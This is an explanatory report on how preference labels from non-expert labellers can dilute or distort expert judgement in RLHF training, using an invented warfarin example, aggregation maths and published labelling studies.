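# Expertise loss in human preference labelling for AI training

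## How human labels train AI systems, and where expert knowledge enters

Expertise loss in human preference labelling is the difference between what an AI model learns from the labels its developers used and what it would have learned from a qualified expert's judgement. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on people's opinions. A person, called a labeller, reads two answers to the same question and picks the one they think is better. The record of that choice, called a preference label, goes into the training data. Many labellers have no training in the subjects they judge, which hardly matters for a birthday poem but may matter a good deal for a question about drug interactions or contract law, where the answer that reads better can be wrong.

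It is not yet known how large the loss is, but there are reasons to think it could be small. A language model has already learned from a lot of medical and legal text before any labeller sees its output. Careless mistakes by individual labellers partly cancel out over thousands of labels. Experts disagree with one another on some questions, and on others, such as how blunt an answer should be, the developer wants a layperson's view.

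### From a medical question to a trained model

In an invented example, a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. It usually isn't, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The model produces two answers. Answer A is warm and well organised, and says that a few days of ibuprofen is fine with food. Answer B is shorter and a little stiff. It advises against ibuprofen, suggests paracetamol, and adds that regular paracetamol can also affect warfarin, so the user should mention it at the next blood test. A pharmacist would immediately choose B, but a labeller without medical training might choose either.

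The standard way to train a model on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model learns to predict human preferences, and the first is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn its language model GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word of internet text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Labellers first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked four to nine answers from best to worst, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs to compare.

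The pairs train a reward model. This is a language model whose final layer the developers replace with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Under the formula, the probability that a labeller prefers A to B depends on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, two points give 88% and three points give 95%. For each label, training adjusts the scores slightly to make the labeller's choice more probable (it minimises −log P, where P is the probability of that choice). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, point out that only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore has no point that means "safe to act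 on", and even when both answers in a pair are dangerous, one is still labelled as better.

If 73% of labellers prefer the warm kind of answer to the stiff kind, the warm kind ends up scoring about one point higher. The scores predict which answers these labellers will pick, and they can do so well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this at Anthropic, the company behind Claude. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels predicted the workers' choices with very well-calibrated probabilities. The data don't show whether the workers chose correctly.

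In the last stage the language model practises. It answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, none of them with human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. To stop it drifting into strange text that happens to score highly, the developers subtract a penalty, so that an answer y to a prompt x earns

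r(x, y) − β log( π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

where π_new and π_start are the probabilities that the model under training and the model it started from give to that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The labeller is by now two steps away. If the reward model has learned that warm reassurance beats stiff caution, the language model learns to reassure, including on drugs that no labeller ever saw a question about.

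Direct preference optimisation, a later method that Liu and colleagues also derive, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It still assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, so a lay labeller's mistake enters training in the same way as it does with a reward model.

### Where the knowledge can drop out

Expertise can be lost when the developer chooses labellers, writes their guidelines, decides how long they have to judge, combines their judgements, or trains on the result.

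In the simplest case, expert knowledge is missing because no experts were hired, as when a company has no pharmacists among its labellers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, lists two standard tests for screening labellers: whether they agree with each other and whether they agree with experts. It describes agreement between labellers as a way to secure consistency. Only agreement with experts tests labellers' knowledge, and only if the "experts" know the subject. For InstructGPT, they were OpenAI's own researchers.

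Written guidelines can give labellers some of the expert knowledge they lack, but they can also spread a single misjudgement across every label. For example, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about one's knowledge.

Time limits what a labeller can check. For WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web before it answers, contractors spent about ten minutes on each comparison, which is enough to follow up a reference. *WebGPT* (2021) describes them as generally highly educated, usually with a degree. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A labeller can spot a dead link in seconds, but checking the ibuprofen claim takes longer, and the labeller first has to suspect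 that something is wrong.

OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's labellers to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge. This keeps out some bad labels, but skipped comparisons provide no training data, so the reward model has to score such answers by generalizing from the comparisons people did label. The rule also relies on labellers to notice what they don't know, and they may not notice when a comparison looks easy.

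Labellers' judgements often can't be combined by vote, because only one person labels each comparison. Most InstructGPT comparisons, for example, were each labelled by one contractor to save money. The reward model instead combines the judgements by fitting one set of scores to everybody's choices at once. Liu and colleagues note that this standard set-up treats all labellers as if they shared one preference mechanism. A common fix multiplies the score difference by a number for each labeller's reliability, so that the choices of reliable people follow the scores more closely. But one number per person can't show how reliability varies by subject, and the same pharmacist may be excellent on warfarin and no better than anyone else on Python.

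The format of the training data discards some information. OpenAI dropped ties, so an expert's verdict that two answers are equally bad is lost. Anthropic's interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred one answer, but Bai and colleagues used this only to remove the weakest preferences, then counted the rest equally. Rejecting an answer because it could put someone in hospital therefore counts as much as preferring one because it is clearly better written.

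The rest of this report refers to two kinds of expertise loss, dilution and distortion. Dilution occurs when expert judgements are present but outvoted or averaged away. Suppose three pharmacists correctly choose answer B and seven lay labellers choose A. A majority vote returns A. If all ten labels go into training separately, the scores settle at a 70% preference for A, a lead of about 0.85 points. A developer who knew which three labels came from pharmacists could still have recovered the right answer. Distortion occurs when labels systematically favour worse answers, for example fluent but wrong ones. If all ten labellers are lay people who prefer A for its tone, the data contain no expert judgement to recover, and a thousand more such labellers would only make the reward model more confident in A. Carelessness does much less harm than either, because a labeller who clicks at random pulls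 scores closer together without favouring any kind of answer, and more data makes up for it.

On a test of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, Anthropic's reward model chose the right answer 86% of the time, while another group had reported 75% for the average person. On a separate sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the workers who had trained it did, though Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. So a reward model can average out its labellers' slips and judge better than they do. In each of its three confident errors on the first test, however, it preferred a polished, misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it strongly preferred a tidy account of the US presidential election that gave the wrong number of electors. That looks like distortion, but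 the evidence is weak because researchers had written the bad answer by hand, the reward model had trained only on machine-written text, and the "better" answer told the user to try Google.

### What agreement figures measure

For most preference labels nobody holds a correct answer to check against, so developers report how often labellers agree. Raw percentages flatter them, because people also agree by luck. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

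kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers each pick the better answer from the same pairs and agree on 73% of them. If each answer is equally likely to be picked, they would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, which means their agreement is a bit less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Raw agreement rates can mislead when tasks have different chance levels. In OpenAI's early work on preference training, random guessing would match another person 25% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its authors agreed with hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Using the same formula to correct for chance gives about 0.17 and 0.28. Anthropic's researchers and workers agreed on about 63% of two-way choices in 2022, but guessing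 would match 50% of the time, so the corrected figure is 0.26, slightly below the 0.28 for summaries. Raw agreement can also be high when labellers choose one answer much more often than the other. If two labellers each mark 90% of outputs as harmless without reading them, they will agree 82% of the time.

Later sections also use Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC). Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction to any number of raters and works when some labels are missing. The ICC is used for numerical ratings and gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items rather than the raters.

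All of these measure consistency, so two lay labellers who both choose the ibuprofen answer agree perfectly whether or not it is correct. Low agreement is just as ambiguous, because the question may be at fault. In the experiments behind *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When the researchers asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53% respectively, and the workers also agreed more often with the researchers. Some of the original disagreement probably came from people weighing the two qualities differently, which expertise in either would not have changed.

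### Who did the labelling in 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI used four selection criteria. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers by quality, and OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with those of its researchers. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and researchers marked these replies out of seven. The fourth criterion was the range of topics or cultural groups for which candidates said they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on the two comparisons with researchers and six out of seven for the writing.

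None of this tested knowledge of medicine, law or any other subject. OpenAI chose instead to look for people who would notice harmful output and be sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and 45.6% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing, compared with 12.4% for open question answering. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, about nine in ten had an undergraduate or master's degree and none had a doctorate. The published results do not include their fields of study.

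These labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (plus or minus 1.5 points), the source of the 73% in the calculation above. OpenAI published no kappa, so the 0.46 is only an illustration. In an earlier project on summaries, OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another 73% of the time. A second group of contractors, from the same suppliers but hired without a screening test, agreed with each other more often, at 77.3%, so screening did not lead to higher agreement.

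Training on the labels improved the models by OpenAI's measures. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, the rate of invented facts fell from 41% to 21%. Labellers can catch these inventions without outside knowledge because they have the source text on the screen. But the models also improved on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that provides no source text, so lay labels seem to have encouraged some truthfulness beyond what labellers could check on the page.

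The reward model could also predict the preferences of people whose labels it had not been trained on. OpenAI split its labellers into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. It predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups it had trained on, so the labellers evidently had similar preferences. Testing the model on a group of doctors would have been more informative.

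Anthropic took a different approach, starting with US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who held the platform's "master" qualification. Bai and colleagues closely reviewed only the most prolific, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They did not filter workers by their agreement with researchers or with each other. They conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge answers well, and hoped that labels from a diverse crowd would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked set. They later measured agreement at 63%, which they called poor and lower than OpenAI's.

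OpenAI's 72.6% and Anthropic's 63% do not show that OpenAI's labels were better, because OpenAI measured how often labellers agreed with each other, Anthropic measured how often workers agreed with researchers, and the two groups judged different text. Neither company tested its labellers against people qualified in the subject of the question, so neither figure measures expertise loss.

Labels can come from ordinary users as well as hired workers. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) reproduce a ChatGPT screen that asks a user to choose between two answers, and they presume that the choice will help train a future reward model. A patient who asks about warfarin may therefore end up grading the advice. Developers now also buy labels from doctors, lawyers and other specialists.

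### What a label is for

Whether any of this is a defect depends on what the labellers were meant to do. In the philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (April 2026), Coyne argues that developers seldom specify this, and distinguishes three possible roles.

A label may extend the designers' judgement to cases they don't have time to judge themselves. The labeller then tries to guess what the designers would say, and the designers may overrule the labeller if they disagree. A label may instead be evidence, either of a fact or of what a community thinks. Designers who ignore it without good reason are making a mistake, as with any other evidence. Or a label may carry authority, in which case the labellers decide the matter because of who they are, somewhat as a jury does. They are typically a random and representative sample of the people affected.

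The roles lead to different choices about whom to hire and how to check the work. The last column applies the roles to the warfarin question.

| Role of the label | Whom to choose | Is agreement between labellers a fair test? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Yes | Should the answer sound warm or neutral? |
| Evidence of a fact | People with expertise in the subject | Yes | Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin? |
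| Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know its views well | No | Do patients find the wording patronising? |
| Authority of those affected | A random, representative sample | No | Should a chatbot give advice on prescription drugs at all? |

Subject expertise makes someone a better-qualified labeller only in the second row. There, Coyne would have developers prefer labellers with the relevant knowledge and perhaps exclude the rest. Coyne gives the example of judging whether a model has a medication dose right, and argues that the designers know no more about this than the labellers do. This reason is incomplete, because a lay labeller knows no more than the designers either, so a lay label is very weak evidence of whether the dose is right. In the third and fourth rows, pharmacists would be the wrong panel, and averaging in lay opinion loses nothing.

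Screening labellers by their agreement with the designers, as in the first row, can penalise expertise. A pharmacist who knows more than the designers could lose points for marking down an answer they liked. Coyne responds that the designers may themselves want the facts to be right, in which case they should select labellers for accuracy, not for similarity to themselves.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI screened its labellers and said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. Coyne classifies Anthropic's project as evidence, because the workers could interpret "helpful" as they saw fit and Anthropic chose them for the quality of their thinking. The second classification is less secure, since good conversation is a weak sign of factual judgement, and Bai and colleagues chose to spot-check writing partly because it was simpler. Coyne also accuses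 both projects of mixing roles, citing a Slack channel where Anthropic supposedly discussed hard cases with its workers and so influenced their independent judgement. Bai and colleagues say the channel was for ensuring fair pay and hearing about problems, so that example may not hold. Coyne's complaint about InstructGPT is stronger. Labellers told to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, personal judgement or community standards. Coyne thinks this kind of confusion may explain some of the low agreement in the field.

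Coyne proposes splitting the task, with separate labellers, instructions and checks for each quality. For the warfarin question, pharmacists would judge what an answer says about the interaction, and patients would judge its wording. Someone must still decide how to weigh a gain in clarity against a small loss in accuracy, and Coyne does not say who should.

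## What formal models predict when expert and lay labels are pooled

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a jury reaches the right verdict when each juror alone is right only slightly more often than not. His jury theorem is the best argument for pooling lay judgement. Suppose five labellers compare the same two answers, each picks the better one 60% of the time, and nobody influences anybody else. The majority is right if at least three of the five are, which has probability

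0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.68

Five mediocre labellers are therefore right 68% of the time together, and 101 of them would be right about 98% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, pooling labels makes a group less accurate when its members are usually wrong. If each labeller is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time.

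Labellers are more accurate on some questions than others, and an average can hide this. Suppose they are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, where most people share a misconception. Their average accuracy is 60%. A majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 80% of the time, but adding more labellers won't raise accuracy further. On the misconception questions, more votes lower accuracy, from 20% with one labeller to 6% with five and almost zero with 101. Condorcet's theorem assumes that people make mistakes independently, which isn't true when they share a misconception.

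### A ten per cent share of experts

Developers rarely collect five votes on one pair of answers, but the Bradley–Terry formula shows what happens when a reward model pools labels across similar pairs. In the warfarin example, suppose, to pick round numbers, that lay labellers prefer the warm, wrong answer A 60% of the time and pharmacists prefer it 5% of the time. If pharmacists supply a tenth of the labels, the share of labels in favour of A is

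0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.545

This makes A's score higher by ln(0.545 / 0.455), or about 0.18 points. The right answer scores higher only when pharmacists supply more than about 18% of the labels.

The last stage of RLHF can enlarge A's small lead of 0.18. Liu and colleagues derive the model that this stage is meant to produce. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.18 multiplies the odds of A by about six. A model that began by giving A and B equally often would end up giving A, the wrong answer, 86% of the time, even though 45.5% of the labels favoured B.

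| Pharmacists' share of the labels | Labels that favour the wrong answer | Score lead of the wrong answer | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 10% | 54.5% | 0.18 | 86% |
| 18.2% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 43.5% | −0.26 | 7% |
| 50% | 32.5% | −0.73 | under 0.1% |

The last column is an idealisation, since practical algorithms only approximate the optimum, but it shows that dilution has a threshold-like effect. When the pharmacists' share is below 18%, their labels barely improve the model's answers, and a little above that the model becomes far more reliable than the pool of labellers who trained it.

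The share of experts needed for the score to favour the right answer depends mostly on how often lay labellers prefer the wrong one. If lay labellers prefer the wrong answer a fraction L of the time and experts do so a fraction E of the time, the experts' share must exceed (L − 0.5) / (L − E). With E at 5%, this is 10% when L is 55% and 36% when L is 75%. If lay labellers guess at random, any share of experts is enough.

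The calculation depends on the experts' share of the labels on questions like this one, which may differ from their share of the workforce. A company whose labellers are 2% pharmacists can still have pharmacists judge every drug question. The calculation also assumes that the pooled labels all concern the same kind of pair and that the reward model weights them equally.

### The voting rule inside preference training

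The outcome is less obvious with more than two possible answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when labels depend on "hidden context", meaning something missing from the reward model's input. That input contains only the question and the answers, so hidden context could be the labeller's income, mood, instructions or, in this case, training in pharmacy.

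Their theorem states that the scores end up ranking answers by Borda count, an old voting rule. For an answer a, this is

Borda(a) = the average, over the other answers b, of the probability that a random labeller prefers a to b

An answer that beats nearly all other answers gets a count close to 1. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

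Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented chatbot that advises US high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. If they supply most of the feedback, the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This helps the majority slightly and may deprive low-income students of a college education. Both groups in this example are right about their own needs, whereas the lay labellers in the warfarin example are mistaken about a fact. The theorem covers both cases because it depends only on the labellers' preferences.

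Each preference label counts equally, however much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a model to numerical scores by least squares would produce the average score, whereas ordinary preference training does not. With averaging, a few very low scores could outweigh many slightly high ones.

The Borda count can also reject the majority's choice. Suppose 55% of labellers know the right answer to the warfarin question, B, and the model has also produced answer C, a clumsier version of A's wrong advice. These labellers rank the answers B, A, C, and the other 45% rank them A, C, B. Answer B beats each rival with 55% of the vote, so its Borda count is 0.55. Answer A gets only 45% against B but 100% against C, so its Borda count is 0.725. Adding C therefore gives the wrong answer the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats it as an established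 weakness of RLHF that an option can lose even if it beats every other option head-to-head.

But the rule can also let a minority win. Suppose instead that C is a clumsier version of the right answer. A lay majority of 55% ranks the answers A, B, C, and the pharmacists, the other 45%, rank them B, C, A. B averages 0.725 and A only 0.55, so the pharmacists' first choice wins. It would win even if they supplied only a little over a third of the labels. Whether a well-informed minority prevails therefore depends partly on which other answers the model generated for comparison.

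A minority that understands the rule could exploit it. A pharmacist who expects to be outvoted on A could lower A's average by ranking it below answers that are even worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues use existing results on voting to show that labellers can have such an incentive to misreport. Few contractors would probably do this deliberately, since they see one comparison at a time and don't know what the others chose.

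The comparison with voting is limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endless answers, many of them nearly identical, and its answers change during training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits this objection to Dai and Fleisig. The theorem is therefore a better guide to which way pooling can go wrong than to how often it does.

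Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to output a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that labellers disagree for reasons that aren't in the model's input. They tested this on Anthropic's training data, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. The method detected the conflict between the two standards without being given any information about it. When the researchers penalised answers with wide ranges, the reward model preferred far fewer "jailbroken" answers (ones a user has tricked a chatbot into giving). For the warfarin question, such a model could flag A and B as disputed, but it couldn't show that the pharmacists were right.

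### Giving labellers different weights

The obvious remedy is to let some people count for more. With a reliability w_j for each labeller j, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(labeller j prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_j (r_A − r_B)))

This is the ordinary formula when w is 1. When w is 0, the labeller chooses at random, and when w is negative, the labeller tends to choose the worse answer. Suppose the right answer's true score is one point higher. A pharmacist who picks it 95% of the time has a reliability of 2.9, and a lay labeller who picks it 40% of the time has a reliability of −0.4. If the developer knew these numbers, one pharmacist's label would carry as much information as about seven lay labels, and a lay vote for A would count as weak evidence for B.

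The developer doesn't know the labellers' error rates, but Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate them that statisticians still use. They were working on patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their method estimates a table of error rates for each observer, such as how often that person records "yes" when the truth is "no". It counts each observer's errors against a provisional set of true answers, then uses the error rates to work out the most probable true answers, giving more weight to accurate observers. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

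*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) extended the method so that it trains a classifier at the same time. The motivating problem was detecting cancer in medical images, where only a biopsy gives the true answer and radiologists range from novices to leading specialists. Raykar and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, the method amounts to a weighted vote in which a labeller's weight is the log-odds of recognising a true "yes" plus the log-odds of recognising a true "no". Someone who is right 90% of the time on both gets a weight of 4.4, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.8, so one 90% labeller outweighs five 60% labellers who all disagree with them. Raykar and colleagues report that their method beat majority voting on simulated and real data.

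*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares ways of combining three labels per item from a simulated pool of five expert and seven mediocre labellers. Majority voting scored 0.854 and Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.887. In another pool, two labellers were usually wrong, and all labellers missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms. The gap there widened to 0.794 against 0.881, because Dawid and Skene's method can account for a person's "no" being less reliable than their "yes". A simpler rule that gave each person a single weight did no better than majority voting in either test.

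Two features of the method limit its use on preference data. It needs several labels on the same item, and most preference comparisons have only one. It also assumes that, for a given true label, labellers err independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplification that has nonetheless proved very useful. Raykar and colleagues write in a footnote that the assumption "is not true in general". They give the example of an advanced cancer, which almost every radiologist spots, so their labels agree more than independence would predict. Labellers who share a misconception also agree more than independence would predict, but on the wrong label.

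### When skill depends on the question

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) allowed for skill that varies by subject. They replaced the fixed reliability with a function of the comparison, so that each labeller is reliable near the centre of some specialism and chooses more randomly further from it. They then asked how much a training system would gain by sending each comparison to the right specialist.

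They tested this with four simulated labellers and two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The walker's average reward was 259 when the system picked labellers at random and 890 when it always picked the labeller with the most relevant expertise. On the pole task the average rose from 396 to 756, but that result is much less certain because there were only five runs of each method and both standard deviations were above 330.

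The system in these tests knew each labeller's true expertise, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman concede would be impossible with real people. Their figures are therefore best read as the gain available if that expertise could be identified. Their labellers also become less reliable outside their specialism but never systematically wrong, so the experiment covers ignorance but not misconception. Some comparisons fell outside everyone's specialism. When the system also favoured pairs of similar behaviours, which are more likely to fall within one labeller's specialism, the walker's reward rose to 950 but the pole's fell to 580.

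Later work tries to estimate how expertise varies. Liu and colleagues describe methods in which a labeller's reliability depends on the type of question or the labeller's background. They also describe a method that jointly chooses the next comparison and the person who will judge it.

### When some labellers are consistently wrong

If a labeller reliably picks the worse answer, the developer can reverse that labeller's choices and use them. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, built this into training for simulated robots. Their method learns the reward model together with a reliability score for each labeller, and a negative score reverses that labeller's choices. Each labeller can judge a different set of pairs, as in most RLHF data.

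The formula depends only on the product of the reliability and the score difference, so reversing the sign of every score and every reliability at once leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The data therefore fit equally well whether the pharmacists are right and the others are wrong, or the reverse. Deciding between these two interpretations requires something outside the formula.

Hosseini and colleagues let the majority of labellers set the direction of the ranking. They start with all scores at zero and all labellers equally trusted, so the first step of training is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, which follows the majority. After that, labellers who agree with that direction gain weight, and those who oppose it lose weight or receive negative weight. They tested the method on simulated labellers, with 200 runs for each mixture. It found the right ranking in every run with three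 reliable labellers and one who consistently preferred the worse option, but in no run with one reliable labeller and three contrary ones. Across all possible mixtures of ten labellers, it was right about 99% of the time when reliable labellers outnumbered contrary ones, and it failed when they did not.

A reward model that pools everyone equally dilutes the one reliable labeller's judgments but still gives them some weight. This method is worse because it gives that labeller negative trust and trains on the reverse of what they said. In the warfarin example, the reversal would probably begin below the same 18% share as before, since the first step follows the pooled labels. The system would then treat a pharmacist's warning as a recommendation.

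In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested how well simulated labellers stand in for people on three movement tasks of this kind. They found that simulated labellers were a good proxy in some circumstances, and that training could turn out similarly well even when simulated and human labels disagreed quite often. This is somewhat reassuring for robotics, but it doesn't show that simulated errors resemble the errors people make about medicine.

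### REALM and labels from real crowds

Labels from real people provide stronger evidence. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on such labels while estimating how far to trust each labeller. It assumes that a labeller answers as the model under training would with probability b, and guesses at random with probability 1 − b. Training adjusts the model and every labeller's b together. When a labeller's choices fit no pattern that the model can learn, their b falls towards zero and their labels stop influencing the model. The method only needs to know who gave which label, and it works even when each item has just one label.

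Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on four classification tasks. For each task, they chose the labellers who agreed least and most with the gold labels, so the spread of skill was wider than a developer would normally face. The table gives test accuracy for a model with 250 million parameters, tiny by current standards, when each item kept all its labels.

| Task | Raw labels | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM | Gold labels |
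|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Toxicity on Wikipedia | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% | 70.2% |

On the first three tasks, REALM beat every alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 points over the next best. On the toxicity task, majority voting did worse than training on the raw labels, so voting lost information. The biggest gain was on personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, where accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.4% when each comment had only one label and no vote was possible.

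On the emotions task, REALM performed about the same as the best alternative, with a gap of −0.2 to +0.4 points, although gold labels would have added almost nine points. REALM reweights labellers, so it can only exploit differences between them, and the labellers on this task were all trained and about equally good.

Ghiasvand and colleagues also simulated labellers on multiple-choice questions, so that they could control who was wrong and how. REALM beat training on raw labels in 152 of 162 set-ups, by 5.0 points on average. In the hardest mixture, one labeller was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. When all three labelled every question, Dawid and Skene's method performed poorly because it treated the two inaccurate labellers as the reliable ones. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with three possible answers, it scored 18.6%, compared with 35.2% for training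 on raw labels and 60.8% for REALM.

REALM's success with this mixture of labellers is a reason to be less pessimistic. PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, has two options per question. The paper describes the weak labellers as near-random, but at 10% accuracy they are almost always wrong, and two of them usually agree on the same wrong answer. A 780-million-parameter model trained on the raw labels scored 26.3%, far below guessing. REALM reached 76.5%, close to the 77.8% achieved with true labels. This is probably because the model had already learned a good deal about everyday physics in earlier training, so the one reliable labeller's answers fitted its predictions better than the others' did.

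This rescue had limits. With nine bad labellers to one good one, a smaller model's accuracy on PIQA fell to 43.6%, from 65.2% with two bad labellers. The rescue also depended on how fast the reliabilities could change during training, and at slow settings the smaller model's accuracy stayed at around 40%. The bad labellers were wrong about everything, in ways that clashed with common sense. By contrast, people who share one plausible mistake about ibuprofen are right about most other things, and the internet text used to train the model may contain the same mistake.

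None of these tasks involved choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The results may not transfer to that task, because every preference label is a choice between two options and REALM estimates skill poorly when there are only two. On PIQA, it estimated the reliable labeller's b at 0.28 when the true value was 0.9, although it still ranked the labellers correctly.

### A lone expert and a shared mistake

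Dawid and Skene's method, signed reliabilities and REALM all infer skill from agreement with other labellers or with the model, so they can fail when one person is right and the rest make the same mistake. Raykar and colleagues argue against majority voting using the case of one true expert among novices who all give the same incorrect label. But their own algorithm starts from a majority vote, so in that case the novices' labels would also determine its first estimate of who is an expert.

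An invented example shows how badly pooling labels can fail. One pharmacist and four lay labellers judge the same 100 comparisons. On 80 ordinary comparisons, each of the five independently picks the better answer 90% of the time. On the other 20, which concern drug interactions, the pharmacist is still right 90% of the time, while each lay labeller picks the fluent but wrong answer 90% of the time.

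| | How often they are right | How often they agree with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 90% | 75% |
| Each lay labeller | 74% | 90% |

Judged by agreement, the pharmacist is the worst labeller in the group. The first round of weighting would give each lay labeller about twice the pharmacist's weight, so the next vote would follow the lay labellers even more closely. Neither further rounds nor more labels from the same people would help, because assuming that the popular answer is correct fits these labels better than assuming the true answer is.

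Keeping only the comparisons on which labellers agree would be no better. It would discard cases where the pharmacist persuaded someone and keep cases where everyone else was confidently wrong. Metcalf and colleagues trained only on high-agreement examples in their movement tasks, and this made no meaningful difference even though shared misconceptions were presumably rare there.

The developer needs information from outside the labels. Gold labels are the most direct kind because they measure whether people are right, but knowing each person's average accuracy isn't enough. Suppose the developer has enough gold labels to learn that the pharmacist is right 90% of the time overall and the lay labellers 74%. On a log-odds scale, their weights are then 2.2 and about 1.05. These weights rank them correctly, but four lay labellers who agree still outweigh the pharmacist by 4.2 to 2.2, and on drug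 questions all four agree on the wrong answer 66% of the time.

Tagging each comparison by subject would let the developer estimate skill separately for drug questions. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) considers two groups of workers, each expert on one type of item and ignorant of the other. It proves that, as the number of items grows, majority voting approaches the truth much faster than Dawid and Skene's method, which uses a single error table per person and so combines their errors on both types. REALM has a version with a separate b for each labeller on each task. When three simulated labellers were each reliable on a different one of three tasks, this version reached 61.4% with the larger model, against 54.9% for raw labels and 64.8% for true ones.

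However, tags alone can make the results worse when labellers share a misconception. On the 20 drug comparisons, the pharmacist agrees with the majority only 15% of the time. A method that allows negative reliabilities would reverse the pharmacist's labels if applied to those comparisons separately. REALM avoided this in its three-task test partly because its simulated labellers spread their errors over several wrong options.

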